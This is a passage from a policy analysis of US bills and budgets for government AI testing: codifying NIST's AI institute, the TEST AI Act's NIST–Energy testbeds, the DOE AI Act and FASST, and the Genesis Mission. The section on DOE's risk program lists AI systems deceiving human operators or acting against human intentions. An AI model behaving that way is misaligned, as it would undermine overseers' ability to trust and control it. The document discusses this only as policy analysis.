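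The limit is poorly drafted. It applies to personnel appointed under "this subsection", which also contains the secretary's power to appoint the institute's ordinary staff. Read literally, the bill would limit all new appointments under that subsection to 15. The sponsors almost certainly meant to limit only the specially paid experts. Ordinary hiring law might offer a way around the problem, and the wording would be easy to fix before a floor vote.

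The dates do not match either, because the bill authorizes $20 million a year for six years, fiscal 2027 through 2032, but the whole section expires five years after enactment. If the president signed the bill on January 2, 2027, the section would expire on January 2, 2032, and the authorization would cover about nine more months of fiscal 2032 in which the program no longer had this legal basis. If Congress had enacted the bill in the summer of 2026, the section would have expired before fiscal 2032 began.

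This mismatch has little effect on funding, since an authorization does not itself provide money. The expiry matters more because it would end the institute's statutory basis, the confidentiality clause and the ban on regulatory use. The bill does not expressly preserve protection for information that companies have already shared. The ordinary exemption for trade secrets would still apply, but a company deciding what to share in 2030 would have to consider what a regulator might do with it in 2032.

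The expiry date also weakens Obernolte's argument that a statute would stop each new administration from remaking the institute. A law enacted in early 2027 would protect the institute when the next presidential term begins in January 2029, but would expire a year before the following term begins in 2033. The institute would then depend on an executive decision again, unless Congress renewed the law.

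### The committee session of June 25

At the markup, Obernolte offered two amendments to loosen the limits in his own bill. One would have raised the funding to $100 million a year. He argued that the institute would have too many responsibilities for the lower amount. The other would have struck the sentence that limits the institute to 15 experts. He withdrew both and said the sponsors would have a better idea of the cost once the bill was ready for "some floor action", Roll Call reported.

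Babin promised to work with the sponsors "to ensure that we get that number right". Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. Her own amendment would have authorized $38 million for fiscal 2027 alone, with $10 million of it reserved for repaying loans already made to the Commerce Department. She withdrew it as well.

The 29 to 0 vote that followed shows support from both parties for a statutory institute with no regulatory power. Members did not have to vote on $100 million a year because the amendments were withdrawn, so their support for that amount is unknown. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026), Lofgren also complained that Republicans had kept some Democratic proposals out of the session by threatening to drop a bill. Her examples included concerns about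 young people's exposure to AI, although she did not name Foushee's amendment.

At the July hearing where Obernolte raised the OpenAI incident, he said the institute would need "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that it could use more resources, in part to recruit skilled people for temporary "tours of duty", but he did not endorse a figure.

The full House had not acted on the bill by mid-November, when AIP listed seven cosponsors, five of them Republicans. The bill is a natural candidate for suspension of the rules because the committee vote was unanimous. That procedure bars floor amendments, so the sponsors would have to settle the funding and correct the dates before the vote.

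### What would change for the institute

The institute already tests models by agreement, so the bill would mostly add duties and legal protections to its existing work. The table compares the institute's present position with the committee's version of the bill.

| Matter | Now | Under the committee's version |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Allowed under NIST's general research powers | Required for five years |
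| Making a company submit a model | No power | No power |
| Keeping company information secret | Depends on general exemptions and the terms of agreements | Specific exemption; no publication without consent |
| Using shared information to regulate the company | No specific ban in a law for the institute | Banned at every level of government |
| Specially paid experts | Shares up to 15 positions with the rest of NIST | Up to 15 of its own |
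| Part in White House AI policy | Invited at the White House's discretion | Guaranteed a place |
| Work with similar institutes abroad | Allowed | Allowed, except in foreign adversaries |

The director would have a guaranteed place in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, which could help a small office that larger agencies might otherwise ignore. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This formal route would not stop White House officials from also asking for informal reports, the practice that worried critics in November.

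None of this would require developers to do anything. Other proposals would impose compulsory duties, including the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

### Representative Lieu's alternative

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, included a different plan for the institute in a much larger bill in the spring of 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) also covers deepfakes, school programs, small businesses and protection for AI whistleblowers. Its section on the institute, which the tracker Bill Sponsor lists under H.R. 8516, resembles the 2024 House bill. It would authorize the same $10 million, create a consortium and extend NIST's hiring power by the same two years.

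Lieu's version gives more weight to safety, a word that appears throughout its description of the institute's purposes. It would require the institute to support research on AI risks over several timescales and to consider how someone could use AI to threaten national or economic security. Under Lieu's version the institute "may" evaluate AI systems, while Obernolte's would require it to do so.

The two bills also treat company information differently. Lieu's section has no special exemption from the Freedom of Information Act and no rule requiring a company's consent before publication. It bans governments from using shared information to regulate the company. This ban is slightly broader than the one in Obernolte's bill because it is not limited to activities related to the information. But Lieu keeps existing reporting requirements in force, a rule the House committee deleted from Obernolte's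 bill. His section also states that it does not require any private company to share data.

Lieu's section would let staff, researchers and members of the public report breaches of scientific integrity anonymously, a more concrete safeguard against altered findings than the review clause in Obernolte's bill. But it authorizes funds only for fiscal 2027, makes the institute's creation depend on appropriations, and expires after six years. NIST's director or a designee would run the institute, so it might not have a full-time head.

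## The TEST AI Act and joint NIST–Energy testbeds

The Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act, or TEST AI Act, is much narrower than the bills to write the institute into law. NIST would work with the Energy Department to build testbeds and use them to develop ways of measuring the AI systems that federal agencies use. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the first version on October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed his AI order. He introduced a rewritten version on May 7, 2025, which omits nearly everything the first had on commercial AI and misuse.

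The current text does not mention the institute. It gives the work to NIST's director, who could assign it to the institute or to another part of NIST.

### Steps and deadlines

The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) would create a pilot program to find out whether testbeds are a practical way to develop measurement standards for AI. The bill does not define "measurement standard", but the term usually means an agreed method that lets different laboratories get comparable results. In each round of the program, NIST would run tests and have people from government, companies and universities review the results.

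The secretaries of Commerce and Energy would first sign a memorandum of understanding giving NIST and other agencies access to the Energy Department's staff and facilities. The Commerce secretary would then set up an Artificial Intelligence Testing Working Group of at most ten members. The two secretaries and NIST's director, or their designees, would fill three of the seats and decide which companies and universities to include. The bill reserves no seat for the agencies that would use the standards, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs. It bars citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, which, read literally, excludes an American who also holds Iranian citizenship.

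The group would write a strategy that sets out the standards needed, a proposed way to develop them and the systems to start with. It would also choose the metrics for judging the pilot. The Commerce secretary would have to publish the strategy online, and NIST would build the testbeds according to it.

| Step | Deadline | Latest day after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two departments | 180 days after enactment | 180 |
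| Working group | 90 days after the agreement | 270 |
| Strategy | One year after the group's creation | 635 |
| Testbeds | Two years after enactment | 730 |
| Report to Congress | 180 days after NIST completes the first demonstration and standards | No fixed limit |

If every step took the full time allowed, NIST would have about three months to turn the strategy into working testbeds. The deadline for the report to Congress depends on the date of the first demonstration, which the bill doesn't set, so NIST might never have to report on a pilot that stalled. The schedule is also slow for AI. Even if Congress had enacted the bill on the day Luján introduced it, the strategy could have come as late as February 2027.

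The bill authorizes no money. NIST would report to Congress on the funding and staff the program needs, but only after building the first testbed. The director could hire "any expert the Director considers necessary", but the clause does not provide higher pay or an exemption from ordinary federal hiring rules.

### The properties to measure

The strategy would have to cover standards for eight properties:

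- reliability
- performance
- capability
- interpretability
- security, including a system's tendency to leak data
- privacy
- data bias
- "bounds for applicability and use cases"

The last item presumably means the conditions under which a system works and the tasks it suits. For example, a system that sorts benefit claims might do well on typed forms and badly on handwritten ones, and an agency would want to know that before relying on it.

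The bill defines none of the eight, and the difference between performance and capability is unclear. Performance might mean how well a system does the job an agency bought it for, and capability might mean everything else it can do, including things the agency does not want. If so, capability would most naturally cover tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. But the working group could also read capability as little more than a list of product features. Interpretability is hard because researchers have no agreed way to measure it.

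### How the bill's scope shrank

The original 2023 text was much more ambitious. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2024) prints it, struck out, beside the Commerce Committee's substitute. Luján's original would have rewritten an existing clause on AI testbeds in the law that governs NIST. The new testbeds would have examined the risks of misuse and supported the development of "guardrails". Agencies would have drawn on the Energy Department's resources to help them oversee commercial uses of AI. The program would also have included yearly assessments of misuse and, if necessary, a classified testbed for work on threats such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

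The committee replaced this with a seven-year pilot for red-teaming and blue-teaming. The pilot's "primary focus" was to be systems that agencies use or are evaluating for future use, which left some room to test others. The committee kept the option of a classified testbed but dropped the language on overseeing commercial AI. It also repealed the existing clause on testbeds, so once the pilot expired, NIST would have had only its general research powers to rely on for AI testbeds.

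The 2025 text drops the repeal, the expiry date, red-teaming, the classified testbed and any mention of weapons. It defines a testbed as a place for "transparent" testing, a word that is not in the committee's definition and is hard to reconcile with classified work.

The sponsors' statements did not reflect the changes to the bill. In *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (Office of Senator Jim Risch, 2025), Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican, said the bill would use the national laboratories "to establish safeguards to prevent misuse". He had used nearly the same words in 2023, when they fairly described the text. The 2025 text contains neither "safeguards" nor "misuse".

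### Models outside the federal government

The pilot covers only AI systems "used by Federal agencies". It excludes any frontier model that no agency uses, however capable, including models that a developer has not released or keeps for its own research. Early warning would be most useful for these unreleased and internal models. The committee's version expressly included systems that an agency was considering. The 2025 version might also cover them, but only through an ambiguous phrase about standards for "systems to be used by Federal agencies".

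The limit would still allow NIST to study a leading company's model if an agency uses a chatbot built on it. But the test would come after the model's release, and its purpose would be to develop a method of measurement, not to decide whether the model is safe enough to use. The bill does not require NIST to test any particular system or require companies to submit one.

The sponsors expect the pilot to have wider effects. It "lays the groundwork for broader national AI evaluation standards", according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Luján Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Improve AI Testing* (2025). This could happen because the federal government is a very large customer, and a company that had already run a test for it would want to show the result to other customers. A hospital or a small city cannot easily design its own tests and might welcome an existing one. The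 bill directs the published strategy at developers, researchers and industrial users as well as agencies.

Vendors have a strong commercial reason to put encryption products through NIST's validation program, because federal agencies must buy validated products to protect sensitive information. Some banks and other private buyers ask for validated products too, which makes the program an encouraging precedent. But the TEST AI Act has no similar purchasing rule. Agencies could ignore the new standards and keep buying as before, and private buyers would have little obvious reason to adopt a standard that the government did not use itself. Congress or the White House budget office could add a purchasing rule later.

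Even with that rule, the standards would spread unevenly, because buyers mostly pay for protection against their own losses. A bank has good reason to ask whether an AI system leaks its customers' data, but much less reason to ask whether a stranger could use the same model to design a pathogen, since avoiding the product would not protect the bank. Standards for reliability, security and privacy could therefore spread among private buyers fairly easily, but a government would probably have to require tests for catastrophic misuse.

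### Why the bill pairs two agencies

NIST knows how to design measurements and get industry to accept them. The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories with large computers, classified facilities and nuclear weapons experts. In 2024, they had four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers. A one-page summary of the 2023 bill from Senator Ben Ray Luján's office, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, goes further and calls the department the only agency with the computing and data "necessary to build and test advanced AI systems". Testing a model is quite different from building one, though. Testers can often query a model while it runs on the developer's own computers, so the laboratories' classified information and specialists are probably harder to replace than their supercomputers.

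The two agencies already have an agreement. Officials signed the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) in July and August 2024, and the departments announced it on October 30. It covers frontier models, both open and proprietary, and divides the work roughly as follows:

| Task | Lead |
|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological threats, classified and unclassified | Energy |
| Classified chemical and biological tests | Energy |
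| Unclassified tests for chemical, biological and cyber threats, autonomy and loss of control | NIST |
| Negotiating with companies for access to models, on behalf of both | NIST |
| Large computers and classified testbeds | Energy |

The Energy Department may also run unclassified chemical and biological tests, before or after a model's release. It can brief NIST staff who have security clearances and a need to know on classified results. A company can therefore negotiate with NIST, a measurement agency, even when the Energy Department's weapons specialists will do the testing.

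The agreement lasts five years, but either side can withdraw on 30 days' notice. It is not legally binding and commits no money, and the Energy Department promises only its "best effort" to meet NIST's requests for computing. The agreement cites Biden's order as background but takes its legal authority from older statutes, so Trump's cancellation of the order did not by itself end the agreement.

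Durbin's office said the 2025 bill would "codify the ongoing collaboration" between the agencies, which is only partly true. The bill would make an agreement compulsory, require the two cabinet secretaries to sign it and have them reassess it every two years. But that agreement would serve the pilot on agency systems, and the bill would not write into law the existing work on frontier models, weapons or tests before release. It also would not guarantee NIST access to the laboratories. The 2023 text provided for access "as may be necessary", and the 2025 text adds "as determined by the Secretary of Energy", so the secretary could refuse if he or she wanted the computers for something else.

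Other projects compete for the laboratories' time. The Energy Department has its own larger AI program, and in August 2026 NIST announced another agreement with the department's Office of Science under the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to speed up science with AI. The announcement covers projects in biotechnology, quantum science, new materials, manufacturing and cybersecurity, but not the testing of AI models.

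### The senators and their laboratories

The bill came out of the Senate National Labs Caucus, an informal group of senators who support the national laboratories. The caucus's four leaders have sponsored both versions, and each represents a state with at least one laboratory: Los Alamos and Sandia in Luján's New Mexico, Argonne and Fermilab in Durbin's Illinois, Idaho National Laboratory in Risch's Idaho, and Oak Ridge in Blackburn's Tennessee.

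The caucus was a revival, though they presented it as new on May 31, 2023. Six days earlier, Durbin, Risch and colleagues (2023) had told fellow senators that it "has not convened in several years". Luján introduced the TEST AI Act five months after the May 31 announcement. He had spent several of those months consulting NIST, the Energy Department and the laboratories, including the two in his state, according to his office's *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems*.

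So the laboratories helped design a program that would give them work. There is still a case for using them, since few other places can test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. But their role in the design helps explain why the bill addresses who should share facilities before it addresses which AI systems most need testing. Local interest also made the bill bipartisan from the start, without requiring the sponsors to agree about how dangerous AI is.

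### Progress in Congress

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the first TEST AI Act on July 31, 2024, at the same session as the Future of AI Innovation Act, which has its own version of the NIST–Energy testbeds. The committee lists it among 24 bills, including ones on hotel fees and sea turtles, that passed together on one voice vote.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) found that the bill would impose no mandate on the private sector, but did not estimate what the testbeds would cost. The same document covers the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which would have required developers of certain high-impact systems to certify that they met federal testing standards, and set civil penalties for violations by those who deploy AI systems. The committee also approved that bill by voice vote on the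 same day, so it did not limit voice-vote approval to voluntary measures.

Cantwell formally reported the TEST AI Act on December 17, 2024, without the written report that usually explains a committee's reasoning. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar with 17 days left in that Congress and never got a floor vote.

The 2025 bill has not got as far. It was referred to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiList's *TEST AI Act of 2025* showed no action after that, and the bill was still in committee in July 2026. It had no House counterpart as of August 2025, according to LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB1633*, although the caucus's leaders had promised to coordinate with the House. John Thune of South Dakota, who cosponsored the 2023 version, has been Senate majority leader since January 2025 and could give the bill floor time, but he was not among the senators who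 reintroduced it.

NIST has meanwhile started a voluntary testbed without the bill. In July 2026 it launched AI Technology Evaluation, which scores models on data that NIST keeps hidden so that developers cannot train on it. The program has three initial tasks, and any developer that accepts its rules can take part, whether or not an agency uses its model (NIST, 2026).

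## The Department of Energy AI Act and the FASST initiative

The Department of Energy AI Act would have given the Energy Department its own AI program, far larger than the pilot it would share with NIST under the TEST AI Act. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, an independent who chaired the Senate energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced the bill on July 10, 2024. It would have written into law Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a plan the department had announced two months earlier. Most of the plan concerned using AI in research, but the bill also included a program to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI systems. Congress never enacted the bill. In November 2025 the Trump administration started a similar research effort, the Genesis Mission, without the risk program.

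### Data, computers, models and applications

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST at an AI exhibition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a model that works like ChatGPT but "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). AIP's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) described the aim as AI models tailored to scientific work. A researcher might ask such a model which of a thousand untried alloys would probably survive inside a fusion reactor.

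The Department of Energy AI Act divided the work into four parts. The department would gather and clean scientific data, some of it classified, to train AI models. It would build or buy computers large enough for the training. It would develop foundation models for open science, energy and national security. Finally, it would adapt those models to particular problems, often with companies and universities.

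The bill would also have created at least eight AI research centers, and the national laboratories would have competed to host them. Each center would have chosen a research goal and a plan for reaching it within seven years. The department would have hired and trained at least 500 new researchers. Other sections dealt with connecting power plants to the grid, the electricity use of data centers, and AI tools to speed up environmental permits. *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (Office of Senator Lisa Murkowski, 2024) includes faster permits for energy and mineral projects in the sponsors' case for the bill.

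### The risk program

The bill would have had the energy secretary run a "comprehensive program" to evaluate and reduce the safety and security risks of AI, in consultation with the Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security secretaries and two intelligence chiefs. The only specific task was to draw up a taxonomy, an organized list of risks relevant to the department's work. The committee's version required the list to include the ability of AI systems to:

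- produce information that the government would classify
- help create nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological threats
- help write malware that endangers critical infrastructure
- deceive a human operator or work against the operator's goals
- act on their own in ways that conflict with human intentions

The last two concern misbehavior by the models themselves, which the 2026 House bill omits from its list of threats to the institute's systems of interest. The energy bill also called for alignment research to prevent such behavior. It treated these problems more seriously than the House bill did two years later, when there was more evidence for them.

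The bill was much weaker on how the testing would work. It did not require the department to test any particular model, and it had no process for getting an unreleased model from its developer. A general clause directed the secretary to seek partnerships with companies and protect the information they shared. The department would have reported the program's findings to Congress every year. Depending on the secretary's interest, these terms could have led to anything from a taxonomy and a few research projects to a serious testing operation.

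The bill also called for testbeds to try out new hardware, software and algorithms, and it defined the word broadly enough to cover instruments, devices and prototypes. Such a testbed might be used to measure whether a new chip trains a climate model faster. It could also be used to test whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, but the bill did not call for such tests.

### The $2.4 billion

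The July 2024 text authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all, for data, computers, models, applications, research centers and the risk program. It reserved at least $30 million a year for each center, or $240 million a year for eight, and at least a tenth of the money for education and training. The text reserved nothing for the risk program, so it gives no figure for testing. The secretary would have decided how much the program got, and large computers could easily have used up most of the remaining money.

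Manchin and Murkowski themselves offered a replacement text, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*. The version the committee reported kept FASST, the centers and the risk program but dropped the $2.4 billion total, the minimum for each center and the share for training. It authorized funding only for a new section on screening foreign visitors to the laboratories, without specifying an amount.

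Congress could still have funded FASST, but appropriators would have had no figure from the expert committee. Even the original bill would only have authorized $2.4 billion a year, although Utility Dive had reported in July that FASST would get that amount as an "annual appropriation".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have provided $300 million a year from 2025 to 2030, according to a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws. That is an eighth of the yearly sum in the original Senate bill.

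### Why the Energy Department claims a role

The bill's findings set out the department's case. Its national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the country's nuclear warheads and uses classified computers to simulate how they would behave. The department also had the world's three fastest supercomputers in November 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). China has since taken the lead in conventional supercomputing, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress.

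For testing, the department's weapons specialists matter more than its computers, because few people elsewhere can tell whether a model's instructions for a nuclear device are dangerous or nonsense. The case for relying on the department is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, because Defense and Homeland Security laboratories also study them. The findings mention a departmental model that forecast the spread of COVID-19, but no special knowledge of either kind of weapon. The department's laboratories do have relevant specialists, however, and the 2024 agreement with NIST gives the department the lead on classified tests in both fields.

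The findings also relied on President Biden's AI order, which gave the energy secretary duties on testbeds and national security. President Trump canceled the order, which removed that part of the argument but did not affect the laboratories' expertise.

### Whether a science program can test AI

Supercomputers bought for physicists are not enough for the government to test commercial AI models, because testers also need access to the models, time to attack them and agreed methods of scoring the results. A test for dangerous abilities might run on the same computer as a fusion simulation, but the two would compete for computing time, and the bill gave the secretary no particular reason to favor the test.

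The Department of Energy argued that the government needs AI expertise of its own. In *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it wrote that the "U.S. government must develop capabilities for this key technology". In a later request for public comment, the department asked how its laboratories could provide "a national AI capability for the public interest". The bill reflected the same thinking by placing research on AI risks and alignment in the part of FASST that would build models. It also had the department develop methods for responsible AI use that other agencies and private companies could adopt.

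This is a reasonable answer on the question of skill. People who have trained large models know many of the ways they fail, and they can study the internal workings of their own models freely, which a commercial developer may not allow with its models. But the department would still have had to negotiate access to every unreleased commercial model.

The bill would also have created a conflict of interest, because the department would have built potentially dangerous models and run the program that evaluated their risks, with no outside check required. The bill defined a foundation model as one that performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It directed the department to develop "best-in-class" foundation models.

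IFP points out that industry has invested more than $100 billion in new data centers and has led in scientific AI models. It suggests that the department might do better to coordinate others' work than to compete in computing. If the laboratories' own models fell far behind the commercial ones, the department would learn less from building them about the models that most need testing.

### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

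The Senate energy committee approved the bill two weeks after Trump won the 2024 election. The bill lapsed in January, when Manchin left the Senate. FASST "never got beyond the planning stage", according to IFP.

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The Department of Energy (2025), which leads the mission, said the goal was to make American research and engineering twice as productive and influential within ten years. McKenzie (2025) reported that administration officials compared its scale to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. The order directs the energy secretary to establish an American Science and Security Platform, which would join the laboratories' computers, data and AI models in one system.

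| Part | FASST in the Senate bill | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific data | Gather, clean and share it | Share it through the new platform |
| Computing | New computers and testbeds | Link existing computers and add new ones |
| Models and applications | Build foundation models and adapt them | Build or adapt models for 26 research challenges |
| Organization | At least eight research centers | Project teams that compete for awards |
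| AI risk program | Required, with no money reserved | No counterpart in the order |
| Legal basis | A statute, if Congress had passed the bill | An executive order |

The department published the 26 challenges in February 2026, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). They include speeding up progress on fusion, improving forecasts of water supply, making nuclear cleanup cheaper and digitizing old nuclear records. Several concern nuclear threats, such as keeping nuclear materials out of the wrong hands, and would use AI to help people detect a danger. None of the aims IFP lists for the 26 challenges is to find out whether AI models are themselves dangerous.

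Almost all of FASST's research side returned, but its risk program did not. The department can still run classified tests of AI models with NIST under the separate 2024 agreement, which does not depend on Genesis.

The department may also have lost a smaller piece of risk work. The Senate bill would have made its Office of Critical and Emerging Technology permanent, with duties that included advising on the accidental or deliberate misuse of new technology. In November 2025, a reorganization made a new Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps responsible for coordinating such technologies. The House Science Committee's description of the new office mentions coordination and planning but not misuse.

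Genesis also makes the department a partner of companies whose models its specialists may have to test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are among at least 24 organizations that have signed memorandums with the department, IFP reports. Members of the mission's consortium are expected to contribute computing power, AI services or expertise in return for access to the department's data and facilities. These partnerships could help testers, since a company that already works with the laboratories may be quicker to share a model, but they could also make officials reluctant to judge a partner harshly.

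### What Genesis costs

Most of the money for Genesis comes from the department's ordinary budget. According to IFP, the department first awarded $320 million to develop the platform and then invited applications for another $294 million to work on the challenges. Much of this came from the Office of Science, the department's main funder of basic research, or from the laboratories' own research funds. The tax and spending law of July 2025 added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration.

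In July 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced the first projects, nearly 300 of them. In October, 18 more awards brought the first-year total to 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Twelve of the 18 were Phase II awards, which go to large teams. Those 12 awards totaled $159 million, or about $13 million each, and the department announced another $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

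The $5 billion reported in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) covers contributions from several federal agencies, so it is not comparable with the $2.4 billion a year that the Senate bill first proposed for one department.

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to run Genesis. That is half of FASST's original yearly sum, but most of it would not have been new money. The request would have cut the Office of Science by $1.11 billion, and total funding for the offices under the same under secretary would have risen by only $116 million. Biological and environmental research would have lost more than half its budget. The House Science Committee's description of the new office's funding lists supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories and partnerships with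 companies, but does not mention testing AI models for danger.

The House's fiscal 2027 spending bill included no money for the new office. It would instead raise the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion, from $8.25 billion in the fiscal 2026 law that Trump signed in January (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). Genesis would still benefit, because the committee lists it among the AI work that the increase supports. The committee also asked the department for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

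In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. The worry is understandable, because the administration's request would have moved $1.2 billion out of the Office of Science. But Congress has not agreed to that transfer, and the Office of Science was already funding some of the work that now counts as Genesis.

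Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 amount by early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own energy spending bill on November 12. A temporary law was funding the department through December 11, and Tom Cole of Oklahoma, who chairs the House committee, proposed extending it to March 19, 2027. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), is dated December 8 and includes full-year funding for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the Energy Department.

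### The bill to codify Genesis

Eight days after Trump signed the Genesis order, Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill to write it into law. The *GENESIS Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) has one operative sentence, which would give the order "the force and effect of law". Neither Trump nor a later president could then change the mission with a new order, which might be awkward while its priorities are still being set.

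The Office of Congressman Mike Kennedy presents the bill as a way for the laboratories to combine AI, scientific data and researchers in one system. The bill authorizes no money, and because it adopts the order as written, it would not restore FASST's risk program. AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* lists two cosponsors, both Republicans, and no action since the bill's introduction.

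## What Congress has appropriated for AI testing at NIST, 2023 to 2026

The institute received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, FedScoop reported. The Biden administration had wanted to more than double NIST's spending on AI. The Trump administration first asked for no increase, then for enough to raise the institute's funding to $27 million.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Authorized for the institute | Appropriated |
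|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing for the institute, which did not yet exist | Nothing | Up to $10 million for the institute; NIST already counted $35 million of AI work |
| 2025 | $82.7 million for all NIST AI work, including the institute | Nothing | $10 million for the institute; $51 million for all AI work |
| 2026 | No increase | Nothing | Up to $10 million for the institute; at least $55 million for all AI work |
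| 2027 | $27 million for the institute; $73 million for all AI work | Nothing yet; $20 million in the pending House bill | No final sum by early December 2026 |

The totals for all AI work are only roughly comparable, because NIST reorganized its budget categories for fiscal 2027.

### What "up to" permits

Congress funds NIST's AI research through a large account that also pays for its other research, such as work on atomic clocks and fire. It has specified the institute's share in the explanatory statement, which appropriators publish alongside the act to describe how they expect agencies to divide the money. The fiscal 2026 statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work. It allows "up to $10,000,000" for expanding that work through the institute.

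The statement therefore sets a minimum for NIST's AI program as a whole but only a maximum for the institute. NIST could spend $4 million on the institute and still comply, but it could not cut its total AI spending to $40 million.

Neither figure has the force of law. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that committee report instructions on how to spend a lump-sum appropriation do not legally bind the agency. Agencies mostly comply anyway, because the same committee members will write next year's bill. Those members also expect notice before an agency moves large sums between programs.

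Appropriators can make the amounts in a committee report binding by requiring them in the bill. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House spending bill for fiscal 2027, reserves $274.6 million of NIST's research account for local projects, often called earmarks. It requires NIST to spend that money in the amounts listed in the committee's report and forbids moving it to anything else. The bill's paragraphs on NIST name no sum for the institute, which tests frontier models, so a university laboratory with an earmark would have a firmer claim on NIST's budget than the institute would.

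### Fiscal 2024 and the technology fund

Fiscal 2024 began on October 1, 2023, a month before the administration announced the institute. Congress did not pass a full-year spending act for NIST until March 2024. Until then, a stopgap law called a continuing resolution funded agencies at roughly the previous year's level.

Under a stopgap, an established laboratory loses the growth it asked for but can continue last year's work. A stopgap is much harder on a new office, which has no budget from the year before. Stopgaps also usually forbid agencies to start activities that Congress did not fund the year before. NIST could begin setting up the institute because it already did AI research, but it had no separate money for hiring.

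The March act allowed the institute up to $10 million but cut NIST's overall funding. The agency's total fell from $1.627 billion to $1.460 billion, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025), a presentation by the official then running NIST's program office. Much of the change was in construction and local projects, but laboratory funding also fell, from $890.5 million to $857.2 million. The institute's money came out of that smaller amount, which in effect left less for other NIST programs.

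The administration also drew on the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017. The fund pays for civilian agencies to replace old computer systems. In July 2024 it awarded $13.8 million to the Energy and Commerce departments, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). MeriTalk reported that $10 million of this was for the institute, an unusual project for the fund.

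NIST's budget papers show transfers from the General Services Administration, which houses the fund, of $5.7 million in fiscal 2024 and $4.3 million in fiscal 2025. These total exactly $10 million and are almost certainly the award. If all of it reached the institute, the institute would have had about $15.7 million in fiscal 2024, $14.3 million in fiscal 2025 and $10 million in fiscal 2026. Its funding would then have fallen by more than a third over two years, although its appropriation never changed.

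Awards from the fund usually come with some duty to repay. That probably explains why Lofgren's withdrawn amendment to the House bill reserved $10 million of its $38 million for repaying loans to the Commerce Department.

### Fiscal 2025: a large request and a year-long stopgap

In March 2024 the Biden administration asked Congress to add $47.7 million and 44 posts to an AI program at NIST that then had $35 million and 28 posts, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024). The increase would have covered both the institute and NIST's other AI testing, but the submission gave no separate figure for either.

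Only about $5.7 million of the increase was for salaries and benefits in the first year. NIST planned to spend $14 million on grants and $13.5 million on research contracts, so outsiders would have done much of the work. It also aimed to evaluate three benchmarks on new AI testbeds in 2025 and 12 in 2029, and forecast that it would evaluate none in any year without the increase.

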